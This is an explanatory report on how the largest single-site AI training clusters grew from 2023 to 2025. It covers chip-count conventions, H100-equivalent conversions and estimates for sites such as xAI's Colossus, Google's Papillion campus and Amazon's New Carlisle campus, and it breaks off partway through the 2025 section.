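# Growth of the Largest Single-Site AI Training Clusters, 2023 to 2025

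## What is a training cluster, and what is being counted?

A training cluster is a large group of specialised computer chips, connected by a fast network so they can train one artificial intelligence (AI) model together. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI train their models on clusters that they own or rent. In early 2023 the largest sites held about 25,000 of these chips, and by the end of 2025 the largest held several hundred thousand. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 large systems, describes growth in the arithmetic used for training as a major driver of progress in AI, and attributes most of that growth to larger and faster clusters.

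Chip counts are hard to compare because the main chips of this period differ in speed by a factor of about eight, and NVIDIA, the largest seller, has counted its own chips in two different ways.

### What the chips do

All the large AI models of this period are neural networks, programs that consist mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The computer runs a batch of examples (for a language model, passages of text) through the network and measures the error in the network's predictions. It then calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch.

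Nearly all the work in this cycle is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, called matrices. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small arithmetic units can do them at the same time. An accelerator is a chip designed to do this. NVIDIA's accelerators include circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply two small matrices and add up the result in a single instruction. Its 2025 Blackwell Ultra chip has 640 of them. NVIDIA's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original use), Google's are called TPUs, and Amazon's training chips are called Trainium.

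The chips in a training run all work on the same set of parameters, with each chip handling part of the data or part of the model. Each chip needs the others' results from one update before it can correctly start the next, so the chips exchange results at every step, over a network that must be fast enough not to leave them idle.

### Site, cluster and run

Sites, training clusters and training runs are easy to confuse in reports about "the largest AI cluster". A site is one contiguous campus, which may hold several buildings. A training cluster is a set of accelerators networked so they can work together on one training run. A training run is the single job that produces a model, and it may use all or part of a cluster.

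Researchers define these terms differently. Pilz and colleagues study "AI supercomputers", meaning systems that can support the training of large models and that stand on one contiguous campus, so each system they count is both a site and a cluster. *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, defines a "GPU cluster" as any large collection of accelerators on one campus and applies the term "AI supercomputer" only to those with high-bandwidth links between the chips. Some owners build GPU clusters without the network that the most demanding AI work needs, so a site can rank high by chip count and still be poorly suited to training a large model.

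Colossus 2 is a single site, but it is not usefully counted as one cluster. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI listed three users for it: SpaceXAI, the coding tool Cursor, and Anthropic, a competing developer. SpaceXAI cannot use the chips that Anthropic rents for its own training runs, even if the buildings are well connected. Even a site with one user may divide its chips among several training runs, smaller experiments and answering customers' queries. A site's total chip count is therefore an upper limit on the size of any training run confined to it.

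Conversely, a cluster may span several campuses, though Epoch AI described this in mid-2026 as uncommon and demonstrated only below the largest scale. Amazon's Project Rainier includes one site in Indiana and another in Mississippi, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates notes that Amazon often uses the name for the Indiana site alone, so a chip count for "Rainier" may cover one campus or two.

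### From chips to training compute

The total arithmetic in a training run, its training compute, follows from four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The first factor is the number of chips used in the run, which may be well below the number on the site. Peak FLOP/s is the highest rate on the maker's data sheet for the number format the run uses. Utilisation, which engineers often call MFU (model FLOP utilisation), is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. It stays below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips. The last factor is the length of the run. Stoppages can count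 as lost seconds or as lower utilisation, but not both.

Suppose that a developer trains on 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The peak rate of an H100 with 8-bit numbers is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. With a utilisation of 40%, a round figure for illustration, the product is

100,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

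Twice as many chips running for half the time would perform the same total computation, provided that utilisation stayed the same. Even with an exact chip count, an outside observer therefore couldn't work out how much compute was used to train a model without also knowing the utilisation and the duration, neither of which is visible from outside the building.

Peak and utilisation also have to refer to the same number format. Formats differ in how many bits (zeros and ones) they use for each number. More bits give more precision, but Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes that they also take more storage and computation. An H100's peak is about 990 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 8-bit numbers. A run that achieves 400 teraFLOP/s per chip therefore has a utilisation of about 40% against the 16-bit peak and about 20% against the 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 40% by the 8-bit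 peak gives twice the true rate. The example above holds only for a run in 8-bit numbers.

### H100-equivalents

Counting chips understates how much the performance of the leading clusters has grown. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 NVIDIA V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's first Colossus site, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that it had more than fifty times the performance.

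A common remedy is to convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database multiplies the number of each type of chip by that chip's peak 8-bit rate, then divides by the H100's rate, 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because, to the best of its knowledge, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers.

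Epoch AI's divisor is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, the H100's "dense" rate for 8-bit floating point. NVIDIA's data sheet gives twice that, 3,958 teraFLOP/s, because it assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the rate of the Tensor Cores for networks whose parameters contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Large training runs generally don't use sparsity, so the dense rate is the relevant one. The data sheet also lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but as the 16-bit rate with sparsity, which is easy to mistake for the dense 8-bit rate.

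| Chip | Maker | First available | Peak 8-bit rate, dense (teraFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | NVIDIA | 2020 | about 600 (integers only) | about 0.3 |
| H100 | NVIDIA | late 2022 | 1,979 | 1 |
| H200 | NVIDIA | 2024 | 1,979 | 1 |
| GB200, per GPU | NVIDIA | late 2024 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| GB300, per GPU | NVIDIA | mid-2025 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| TPU v6e | Google | late 2024 | about 1,800 | about 0.9 |
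| TPU v7 | Google | late 2025 | about 4,600 | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | late 2024 | 1,299 | 0.66 |

The GB200 figure comes from NVIDIA's rating for a whole rack, the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and is rated at 720 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit floating point. That is 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU with sparsity and 5 petaFLOP/s (5,000 teraFLOP/s) without, which is 2.53 times the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s. The same GPU outside such a system, called the B200, is rated about 10% lower, at roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rates Trainium2 at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, or 0.656 H100-equivalents, so one H100 equals about one and a half Trainium2 chips. The H200 has the same rating as the H100 because, as the US think tank IFP explains, the two share one logic die (the silicon that does the computing) and differ in their memory.

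Other rows are based on inference. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so when NVIDIA puts the H100 at up to six times the speed of an A100, it is comparing 8-bit numbers on the H100 with 16-bit numbers on the A100. The narrower format accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about three. This is consistent with AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which places the A100 a little above a quarter of an H100 on an index that multiplies speed by bit width.

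Google's rows come from Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* puts the TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the v6e's performance per dollar in late 2025 at 5.9 times that of NVIDIA's H100 and H200. At Epoch AI's estimated prices of about $4,100 for the v6e and $25,600 for the NVIDIA chips, a v6e is equivalent to roughly 0.9 H100s. Google's earlier generations in the period were the v4 (2022), v5e (2023) and v5p (2023). Of these, the v5p was the one designed for training.

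### One hundred thousand chips, three ways

A newspaper could describe each of the three clusters below as having 100,000 AI chips, even though their computing power differs greatly. The comparison again assumes 40% utilisation.

| 100,000 of | Peak 8-bit rate (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 100,000 | 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 90 |
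| GB200 GPU | 5.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 253,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 36 |
| Trainium2 | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 66,000 | 4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 137 |

The GB200 cluster is almost four times as fast as the Trainium2 cluster. To match the theoretical speed of 100,000 H100s, a developer would need about 40,000 GB200 GPUs or 152,000 Trainium2 chips.

For these three chips, the ranking hardly depends on the number format. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives 2,500 teraFLOP/s for a GB200 GPU in 16-bit numbers, and AWS gives 667 for Trainium2. Compared with the H100's 990, the ratios are again about 2.5 and 0.67. The format matters more for some other chips. Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 in 8-bit numbers, but its 16-bit rate is almost unchanged according to AWS's specifications, so it equals 1.3 H100s in an 8-bit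 comparison and 0.7 in a 16-bit one. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, but its peak rate for matrix arithmetic is higher only in 4-bit numbers, a format that NVIDIA promotes mainly for running finished models. The GB300 rack is rated at only 24 petaOP/s in 8-bit integers, a thirtieth of its 8-bit floating-point rate, so "8-bit" has to mean floating point for that chip.

Old announcements need the same care. AWS first said that 100,000 Trainium2 chips would deliver 65 exaFLOP/s (6.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>), or 650 teraFLOP/s per chip, half the figure in the table. Tom's Hardware's *AWS building ExaFLOPS-class supercomputer for AI with hundreds of thousands Trainium2 processors* treats this as a conservative early estimate. But the chip's 16-bit rating is 667 teraFLOP/s, which suggests that AWS was simply quoting 16-bit performance.

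H100-equivalents compare chips by peak computing rate and ignore memory and the network between chips. An H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory therefore counts the same as an H100 with 80. NVIDIA has projected that about 32,800 GPUs in GB200 racks would train a very large language model four times as fast as the same number of H100s, although their peak rate is only 2.5 times as high. This is a vendor's projection for a favourable case, but if it is roughly right, the newer chips also reach a higher utilisation on such models, and the conversion understates their performance. Published site totals contain further errors because most start from estimates of power or chip type.

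### What counts as one GPU

The last complication is that one GPU can contain more than one logic die. An H100 has one. A Blackwell GPU, the type in GB200 and GB300 systems, has two, which NVIDIA joins with a very fast link so that software can treat them as a single GPU. Much of the increase from 1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents therefore comes from putting two dies in one package, since each Blackwell die is equivalent to about 1.26 H100s. The transistor count rises by a similar ratio, 2.6, from 80 billion in an H100 to 208 billion in a Blackwell GPU. A Trainium2 chip also contains two compute dies, and Amazon counts it as one chip.

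NVIDIA has not counted GPUs consistently. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported that 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped. His slide specified two GPUs per chip in small print, so Epoch AI concluded that he was counting dies and that the usual count, of packages, was 3 million. Counted by dies, an NVL72 rack would hold 144 GPUs, though the 72 in its name refers to packages.

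Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a "superchip" that combines two Blackwell GPUs with one CPU, and an NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips. A company's announcement of "50,000 GB200s" can therefore be read in at least three ways. If the figure counts GPUs, the site has about 126,000 H100-equivalents. If it counts superchips, the site has 100,000 GPUs, or about 253,000 H100-equivalents. If it counts dies, the site has only about 63,000 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but it compares several sources in each case to determine the most likely meaning.

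## Who built the largest clusters between 2023 and early 2025?

Until the middle of 2024, the largest GPU clusters with published or widely accepted chip counts held roughly 12,000 to 25,000 chips. In September 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a cluster of 100,000 chips at one site in Memphis, and by February 2025 it had about 200,000 there. Google and Meta probably had sites of similar computing power by the end of 2024, but the evidence for them is less direct.

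### The starting point

Governments owned the largest AI machines in 2019. Summit, the Oak Ridge system with 27,648 V100s, drew 13 megawatts (MW) and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, according to Pilz and colleagues. The US Department of Energy ran it for many branches of science, so it was rarely used to train a single large neural network.

Two Chinese machines make it hard to say who first reached a given number of chips. Tianhe-2, from 2013, had 48,000 accelerators, but by 2019 it was no longer among the ten fastest systems for AI. Sunway OceanLight passed 100,000 processors before any American company announced that many. Pilz and colleagues include it in their data, but with some hesitation because its processors serve mainly as CPUs.

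The usual baseline for commercial AI is the cluster that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has not published the cluster's size. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated that OpenAI used about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days and performed about 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They put the cluster's peak at 6.28 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which implies a utilisation of 40% to 44%. Another common estimate is 25,000 chips, which would need a utilisation of only about a third to do the same computation in 95 days. Both utilisation figures are plausible for a training run of that period, so the count is best given as 20,000 to 25,000. Pilz and colleagues list the system as a Microsoft cluster, probably in Iowa.

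The cluster had no more chips than Summit, but its A100s gave it more than one and a half times Summit's peak performance. The larger change was in how companies used such machines. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had long operated big GPU clusters, but *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that many jobs normally shared them. Training an image-recognition network took tens or hundreds of GPUs, while a large language model could occupy the whole cluster for weeks.

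Meta went through the same change a little later. In 2022 its clusters had about 6,000 GPUs, and a training job used 128 to 512 of them, according to Measured AI's newsletter article *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, which draws on Meta's own figures. In 2023 the clusters grew to between 16,000 and 24,000 GPUs, and Meta ran single jobs on 16,000.

### The plateau of 2023 and early 2024

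The best-documented systems of this period are Meta's. The company built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each and used them for work including training its Llama 3 models, according to Trueman's *Meta details its two new data center scale clusters* in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. Measured AI dates both to late 2023. One cluster used InfiniBand, a networking technology from scientific supercomputing, and the other used RoCE, which provides similar direct transfers between machines' memories over Ethernet, the standard network in ordinary data centres.

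Meta's largest known training run of the period, for Llama 3.1 405B, used 16,384 H100s (Rahman, 2024, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*), two-thirds of the number in one of these two clusters. Pilz and colleagues presume that the run took place on one of them, though Meta has not made clear which.

Meta used about as many chips as OpenAI had, but they were a newer generation with more computing power. At 16-bit precision, 16,384 H100s have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or 2.6 times that of the 20,000 A100s estimated for GPT-4. Meta's full cluster of 24,576 H100s has almost four times the GPT-4 cluster's peak.

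ByteDance's largest published run was smaller than the estimated GPT-4 run. Jiang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% utilisation. The GPUs appear to have been from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, since the paper names Ampere GPUs in other tests on the same cluster. If they had the A100's peak rate, the run performed about 2.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations per second. That is about 80% of the 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> implied by the GPT-4 estimate, with at most 60% as many chips.

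Much of that efficiency came from software. On the same 12,288 GPUs, ByteDance's system was 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source training program. With Megatron-LM, ByteDance would have needed about 16,500 GPUs to train at the same speed, or more if utilisation fell at the larger size. The test model was simpler than GPT-4 is believed to be, so part of the difference from OpenAI may reflect an easier task. The paper also describes a production run with hundreds of billions of parameters that lasted several weeks, but it does not give the run's chip count. It gives the size of ByteDance's largest cluster only as "over 10,000 GPUs".

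Other developers worked at a similar scale. xAI trained Grok-2, released in August 2024, on about 15,000 H100s rented from Oracle. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer and the cluster planned by the start-up Inflection were comparable H100 systems. Google trained Gemini Ultra on more chips than Meta used for Llama 3.1, according to Rahman. Google did not publish the number, and it spread some of its training over several campuses.

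Released models are further evidence of a plateau. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball observed that every released model was still roughly at the level of GPT-4, which they attributed to similar amounts of training compute. Google, NVIDIA and Meta had each used about as much compute on a single model as OpenAI had on GPT-4, or somewhat more. OpenAI had obtained more compute since GPT-4 but had used most of it for smaller models that were cheaper to run.

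The public record of these systems has large gaps. Pilz and colleagues could match only about half of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025 to a system in their data, and several of those matches are guesses. They found no system for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. An undisclosed cluster of 30,000 or 40,000 GPUs could easily have existed in 2023. A much larger one is less likely, because NVIDIA shipped about 500,000 H100s in the whole year, according to press estimates.

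### Why 100,000 chips had to wait

By June 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI, and Meta were all trying to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Patel and Nishball describe the projects as heavily limited by a shortage of power and data-centre space. These were bigger obstacles than money, although the servers alone would cost over $4 billion.

An H100 draws 700 watts. The processors, network cards and power supplies in its server add about 575 watts per GPU, and the cluster's storage, switches and other equipment add roughly another 10%, bringing the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, or 140 MW for 100,000. Patel and Nishball round the total to about 150 MW. El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory, needs about 30 MW.

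Electricity was scarce but cheap compared with the chips. Patel and Nishball estimate that a cluster of this size would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, including cooling, at a cost of about $124 million, or around 3% of the price of the servers. A developer could therefore afford to pay well above the normal rate for electricity if that brought the chips into use sooner.

Finding a building was just as difficult. According to Patel and Nishball, no single data-centre building in mid-2024 had room for a new 150 MW deployment. Epoch AI's site estimates are consistent with this. They imply about 79 MW per building on Google's Papillion campus, 45 MW per building at a Meta site in Oregon, and 40 MW for each of the first two buildings at a Microsoft site in Arizona. At those sizes, 100,000 H100s would fill two to four buildings.

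Spreading the chips over several buildings makes the network more expensive. Inside a building, engineers can connect the switches with copper cables or with cheap optical links that reach about 50 metres. Optical links that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost two and a half times as much, and longer ones cost at least ten times as much. Builders therefore divide a large cluster into "islands", with fast connections inside each island and slower ones between them. In a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the connections between the eight islands had a seventh of the capacity of those inside them.

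Patel and Nishball's example of a cluster of about 100,000 chips consists of four islands with 24,576 H100s each, essentially four of Meta's 2023 clusters joined together. The components and much of the network design were already familiar, but the companies lacked a site with 150 MW of power where they could put four such clusters side by side.

Chip supply had also been a constraint, but it was easing. In 2023, 100,000 H100s would have been about a fifth of NVIDIA's estimated shipments. In 2024, they would have been only 5%, based on the estimate of 2 million that Pilz and colleagues cite.

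### Colossus 1

xAI got around the shortage of buildings by converting a factory. In Memphis, Tennessee, it took over a plant where Electrolux had made household appliances. The company had been told to expect a construction time of 24 months, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, and decided to manage the project itself.

On 2 September 2024, Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online over the weekend, and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, *Fortune*). Counting back 122 days gives a start in early May, which matches xAI's own timeline, although Hetzner reports that the company chose the site only in June. The number of chips working together at launch is disputed.

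Most of the 122 days went into preparing the building. Installing the computers took 19 days, as NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that October. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* describes how the hardware fits together:

- Each server holds eight H100s with liquid cooling.
- A rack holds eight servers, or 64 GPUs.
- Eight racks form an array of 512 GPUs, and the initial system had almost 200 arrays.

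The arrays are in four halls. Each hall holds about 25,000 GPUs, as many as one of Meta's clusters from the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 working H100s on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 three weeks later.

xAI chose NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment over InfiniBand for the network. Each GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network card, and each server has one more for general traffic. Meta had already trained on an Ethernet cluster a quarter the size. An InfiniBand network for 100,000 GPUs would have needed four layers of switches, which Patel and Nishball considered extremely expensive.

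The power supply was harder to speed up than construction. The local utility estimated that Colossus would need a million gallons of cooling water a day and up to 150 MW of power. In July 2024 the site had only 8 MW, and the substation serving it could deliver at most 50 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 8 MW is enough for fewer than 6,000 H100s and 50 MW for about 36,000. xAI covered the shortfall with portable gas-fired generators and used Tesla batteries to smooth rapid swings in demand. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power provider, later approved a supply of more than 100 MW.

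The project's speed caused alarm in Memphis. Hetzner reports concern about the strain on the city's resources and about how quickly officials had agreed to the plan. The generators drew further objections because the area already had poor air quality.

xAI had two advantages besides the factory. In May 2024 it had raised $6 billion from investors, more than the $4 billion or so that servers for 100,000 H100s would cost. It also gained time by taking AI chips meant for Tesla, the car company that Musk runs. With Colossus it went from about 15,000 H100s for Grok-2 to 100,000 for its successor, Grok-3.

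Musk's September announcement included a plan to double the site within a few months. xAI says this second phase took 92 days and that the site reached full scale in February 2025, 276 days after breaking ground. The two phases add up to only 214 days, so if all three figures are right, the second phase began around the start of November, about two months after the first launch. Epoch AI dates the doubled capacity to 17 February 2025.

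Accounts of the chips in the larger system differ. Musk said that its 200,000 chips would include 50,000 H200s, and Pilz and colleagues consider a mix of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s likely. xAI's web page on the system lists all 200,000 as H100s, but elsewhere gives the number as 180,000. The H100 and H200 have the same peak rate, so 200,000 chips are 200,000 H100-equivalents whatever the mix. Some press reports misdescribed the H200, which Hetzner called roughly twice as powerful as the H100 and Data Center Frontier assigned to the later Blackwell generation.

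Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus at that size needed about 300 MW and contained about $7 billion of hardware, 23 times the power of Summit and 35 times its cost. It also had 4.5 times the computing performance of El Capitan, by then the largest known publicly owned AI system.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta assembled a cluster of 129,000 H100s at about the same time, also in existing buildings. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports on a September 2025 conference talk in which Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, described the project. Meta was evidently short of space with power, because it took five of its own neighbouring data centres out of service and moved thousands of racks to make room for the GPUs. The buildings had been handling live traffic, which Meta had to shift elsewhere without users noticing.

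The date of this cluster is uncertain. Measured AI places it in late 2023, soon after the two clusters of 24,576, but a completion date in 2024 is more likely. A cluster of 129,000 H100s would have taken about a quarter of those NVIDIA is thought to have shipped in 2023, and in June 2024 Patel and Nishball listed Meta among the companies still racing to reach 100,000 in one cluster.

Meta may have had a second site of this size. Epoch AI's *Meta-QTS Hillsboro 2* describes an Oregon campus that Meta probably uses, with an estimated 124,000 H100s and 180 MW. The campus does not match the description of the 129,000-GPU cluster, despite the similar chip count. Hillsboro 2 has four buildings, built on newly cleared land after 2021, while Song spoke of five existing data centres that Meta had emptied.

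The timeline for Hillsboro comes from satellite images. Globaia, a mapping site that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists one building with about 31,000 H100s as operating in August 2023 and all four buildings as operating by 8 November 2024. A satellite image from the November date showed the last three buildings free of construction vehicles, but any of them could have opened earlier. If capacity grew at a steady rate between the two dates, the site would have passed 100,000 H100s in July 2024, before Colossus opened. However, the chip count is inferred from the power capacity, and nobody has confirmed that the buildings were full.

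Estimates for Microsoft conflict. Its campus in Goodyear, Arizona, probably served OpenAI. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces a list of clusters from Epoch AI, puts the campus at 100,000 H100-equivalents and 143 MW, without a date. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, a later and more detailed profile, estimates 29,000 H100-equivalents in April 2023 and 58,000 from January 2025, when the second building opened. It estimates that the campus did not pass 100,000 until September 2025.

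The more detailed profile is the better guide because it ties each increase to a particular building. Its first figure is still somewhat doubtful, because the H100 had been on sale for only about half a year in April 2023, so Microsoft may have taken months to fill the building or started with older chips. Epoch AI lists another Microsoft site for OpenAI, Project Osmium, at 150,000 H100-equivalents from 1 March 2025, just after the period covered here.

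### Google's Papillion campus

Google published no chip count for any of its sites, so estimates start from the buildings. Epoch AI inferred from water vapour above the cooling towers at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, that the first building was running in January 2023 and the second in February 2024. A third appeared operational on 3 August 2024. In its series of record holders, Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, which made it the largest AI site known at that date.

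Epoch AI's *Google Papillion*, updated in October 2026, raises the estimate to 101,000 H100-equivalents starting in August 2024, with 237 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $9 billion. By this estimate, Papillion was about as large as Colossus when xAI announced its 100,000 H100s. The difference of about 1% is not meaningful in an estimate based on cooling towers.

The number of chips depends on which TPU generations Google installed. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of the v4, v5e and v5p. Each v5e counts as about 0.2 H100-equivalents, based on other Google sites in the same data. With that ratio, values of 0.139 for the v4 and 0.464 for the v5p reproduce Papillion's total to within 0.2%. The table shows how many chips the campus would have held if all of them were one type.

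| If every chip were a | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips for 80,000 H100-equivalents | Chips for 101,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 0.139 | 576,000 | 723,000 |
| TPU v5e | 0.199 | 402,000 | 505,000 |
| TPU v5p | 0.464 | 172,000 | 217,000 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 86,000 | 108,000 |

The v6e came out a few months too late for this estimate. The table includes it because it is the only chip that would have left Papillion with fewer chips than Colossus had at launch, and only if the older total is used. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* rates the v6e at 4.7 times the peak performance of the v5e, which agrees with the ratio in the table.

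The lowest possible count in August 2024 was therefore about 172,000, assuming the campus had only v5p chips and using the older total. An all-v5p campus is unlikely, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its chip-sales estimates models Google's 2024 TPU output as a mix of v5e and v5p. Globaia's copy of the data lists 261,000 v5e, 115,000 v4 and 70,000 v5p chips at Papillion, about 447,000 in all. That is more than four times as many chips as Colossus had in September 2024, and more than twice as many as it had in February 2025.

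If this is right, the 2023 plateau did not extend to Google. In the same data, Papillion's first building has 21,000 H100-equivalents in January 2023, about three times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. The data also date all 115,000 v4 chips to that month. But the date strictly applies to the building. The v4 chips account for only about 16,000 of the 21,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest seems to be later TPUs that Google could not have installed by then.

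A large number of TPUs on one campus is also weaker evidence of a large training cluster than Musk's announcement was. Epoch AI describes Google DeepMind's use of Papillion as speculative. More than half of the chips in its estimate are v5e, and only 70,000 are v5p, which Google designed for training. Google's fastest links joined at most 8,960 chips at the time, according to Patel and Nishball. Larger training runs had to use the ordinary data-centre network between these groups of chips, though Google made that network stronger than most operators do.

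### The record up to February 2025

Which site was largest in late 2024 depends on the measure and on how reliable the satellite estimates are. Papillion probably had the most chips throughout. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI originally estimated that Colossus overtook Papillion in September 2024. Its newer estimates show the two sites as equal at that point and Hillsboro 2 ahead of both by November. Meta's 129,000-GPU cluster may also have been ahead of Colossus. After doubling in size, Colossus had more computing power than any of the others in February 2025.

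Several other sites were more than half as large as the first phase of Colossus. In the same series, Epoch AI puts Google's New Albany campus at 54,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, a STACK Infrastructure data centre at 61,000 in October, and Google's Omaha campus at 65,000 in November. It does not name a user for the STACK site.

The table lists the main systems by date. H100-equivalents are at 8-bit precision except for Summit, where the comparison uses 16-bit numbers.

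| System | Owner | Chips | Operational | H100-equivalents | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 27,648 V100s | by January 2019 | under 4,000 | Public records, in Pilz and colleagues |
| GPT-4 cluster, probably Iowa | Microsoft, for OpenAI | 20,000–25,000 A100s | before March 2023 | 6,000–7,500 | Analysts' estimate, Patel and Nishball |
| Papillion, first building | Google | Over 100,000 TPUs | January 2023 | 21,000 | Satellite images, Epoch AI |
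| Goodyear, first building | Microsoft | About 29,000, if H100s | April 2023 | 29,000 | Satellite images, Epoch AI |
| Hillsboro 2, first building | Probably Meta | 31,000 H100s | August 2023 | 31,000 | Satellite images, Globaia |
| Two Llama 3 clusters | Meta | 24,576 H100s each | late 2023 | 24,576 each | Company statement, via Trueman |
| MegaScale run | ByteDance | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | by February 2024 | about 3,700 | Company's paper, Jiang and colleagues |
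| Papillion, three buildings | Google | About 447,000 TPUs | August 2024 | 101,000 (earlier estimate: 80,000) | Satellite images and permits, Epoch AI |
| Colossus 1, first phase | xAI | 100,000 H100s | September 2024 | 100,000 | Owner's announcement, via Hetzner |
| Five-building cluster | Meta | 129,000 H100s | probably 2024 | 129,000 | Executive's talk, via Oladimeji |
| Hillsboro 2, four buildings | Probably Meta | 124,000 H100s | by November 2024 | 124,000 | Satellite images, Epoch AI |
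| Goodyear, two buildings | Microsoft | About 58,000, if H100s | January 2025 | 58,000 (another list: 100,000) | Satellite images, Epoch AI |
| Colossus 1, second phase | xAI | About 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | February 2025 | 200,000 | Owner's statement, xAI; chip mix from Pilz and colleagues |

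## Which site was the largest in the rest of 2025, and what has happened since?

Which site was the largest after February 2025 depends on the measure. Colossus 1 had the most computing power until about June, when Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed it. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, Georgia, took the lead in October, and New Carlisle regained it in December. New Carlisle had the most electric power, and probably the most chips, from June to the end of the year. Colossus 1 had the most NVIDIA GPUs all year.

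Most of the capacities and dates below are estimates by Epoch AI. It revised several of them during 2026, some by a large factor, so some differ from the record series it published in June 2026.

### New Carlisle

Amazon built the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as part of Project Rainier. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the campus would handle inference (running finished models for users) as well as training.

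Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the first seven buildings at 300,000 H100-equivalents and 398 MW from 23 June 2025. Amazon did not announce an opening on that day. Epoch AI chose the date because all seven roofs had by then been complete for over five months, its usual allowance for fitting out a building. Since one Trainium2 equals 0.656 H100s, the seven buildings held

300,000 ÷ 0.656 ≈ 457,000 chips,

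or about 65,000 each.

In October 2025 the chief executive of AWS said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. SiliconANGLE reported nearly 500,000, in seven buildings. A count of 500,000 is 9% above Epoch AI's estimate and would raise the campus to 328,000 H100-equivalents. This is good evidence for the size of the site, but it does not establish when the site overtook Colossus 1, because the chips could have started running at any time up to October. If many of them started late in the summer, Colossus 1 kept its lead for longer.

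Four more buildings brought the campus to 471,000 H100-equivalents (about 718,000 chips) and 626 MW in December. This estimate relies on a satellite image from 23 December. By then, the four buildings had had roofs for more than seven months, and the backup generators looked complete.

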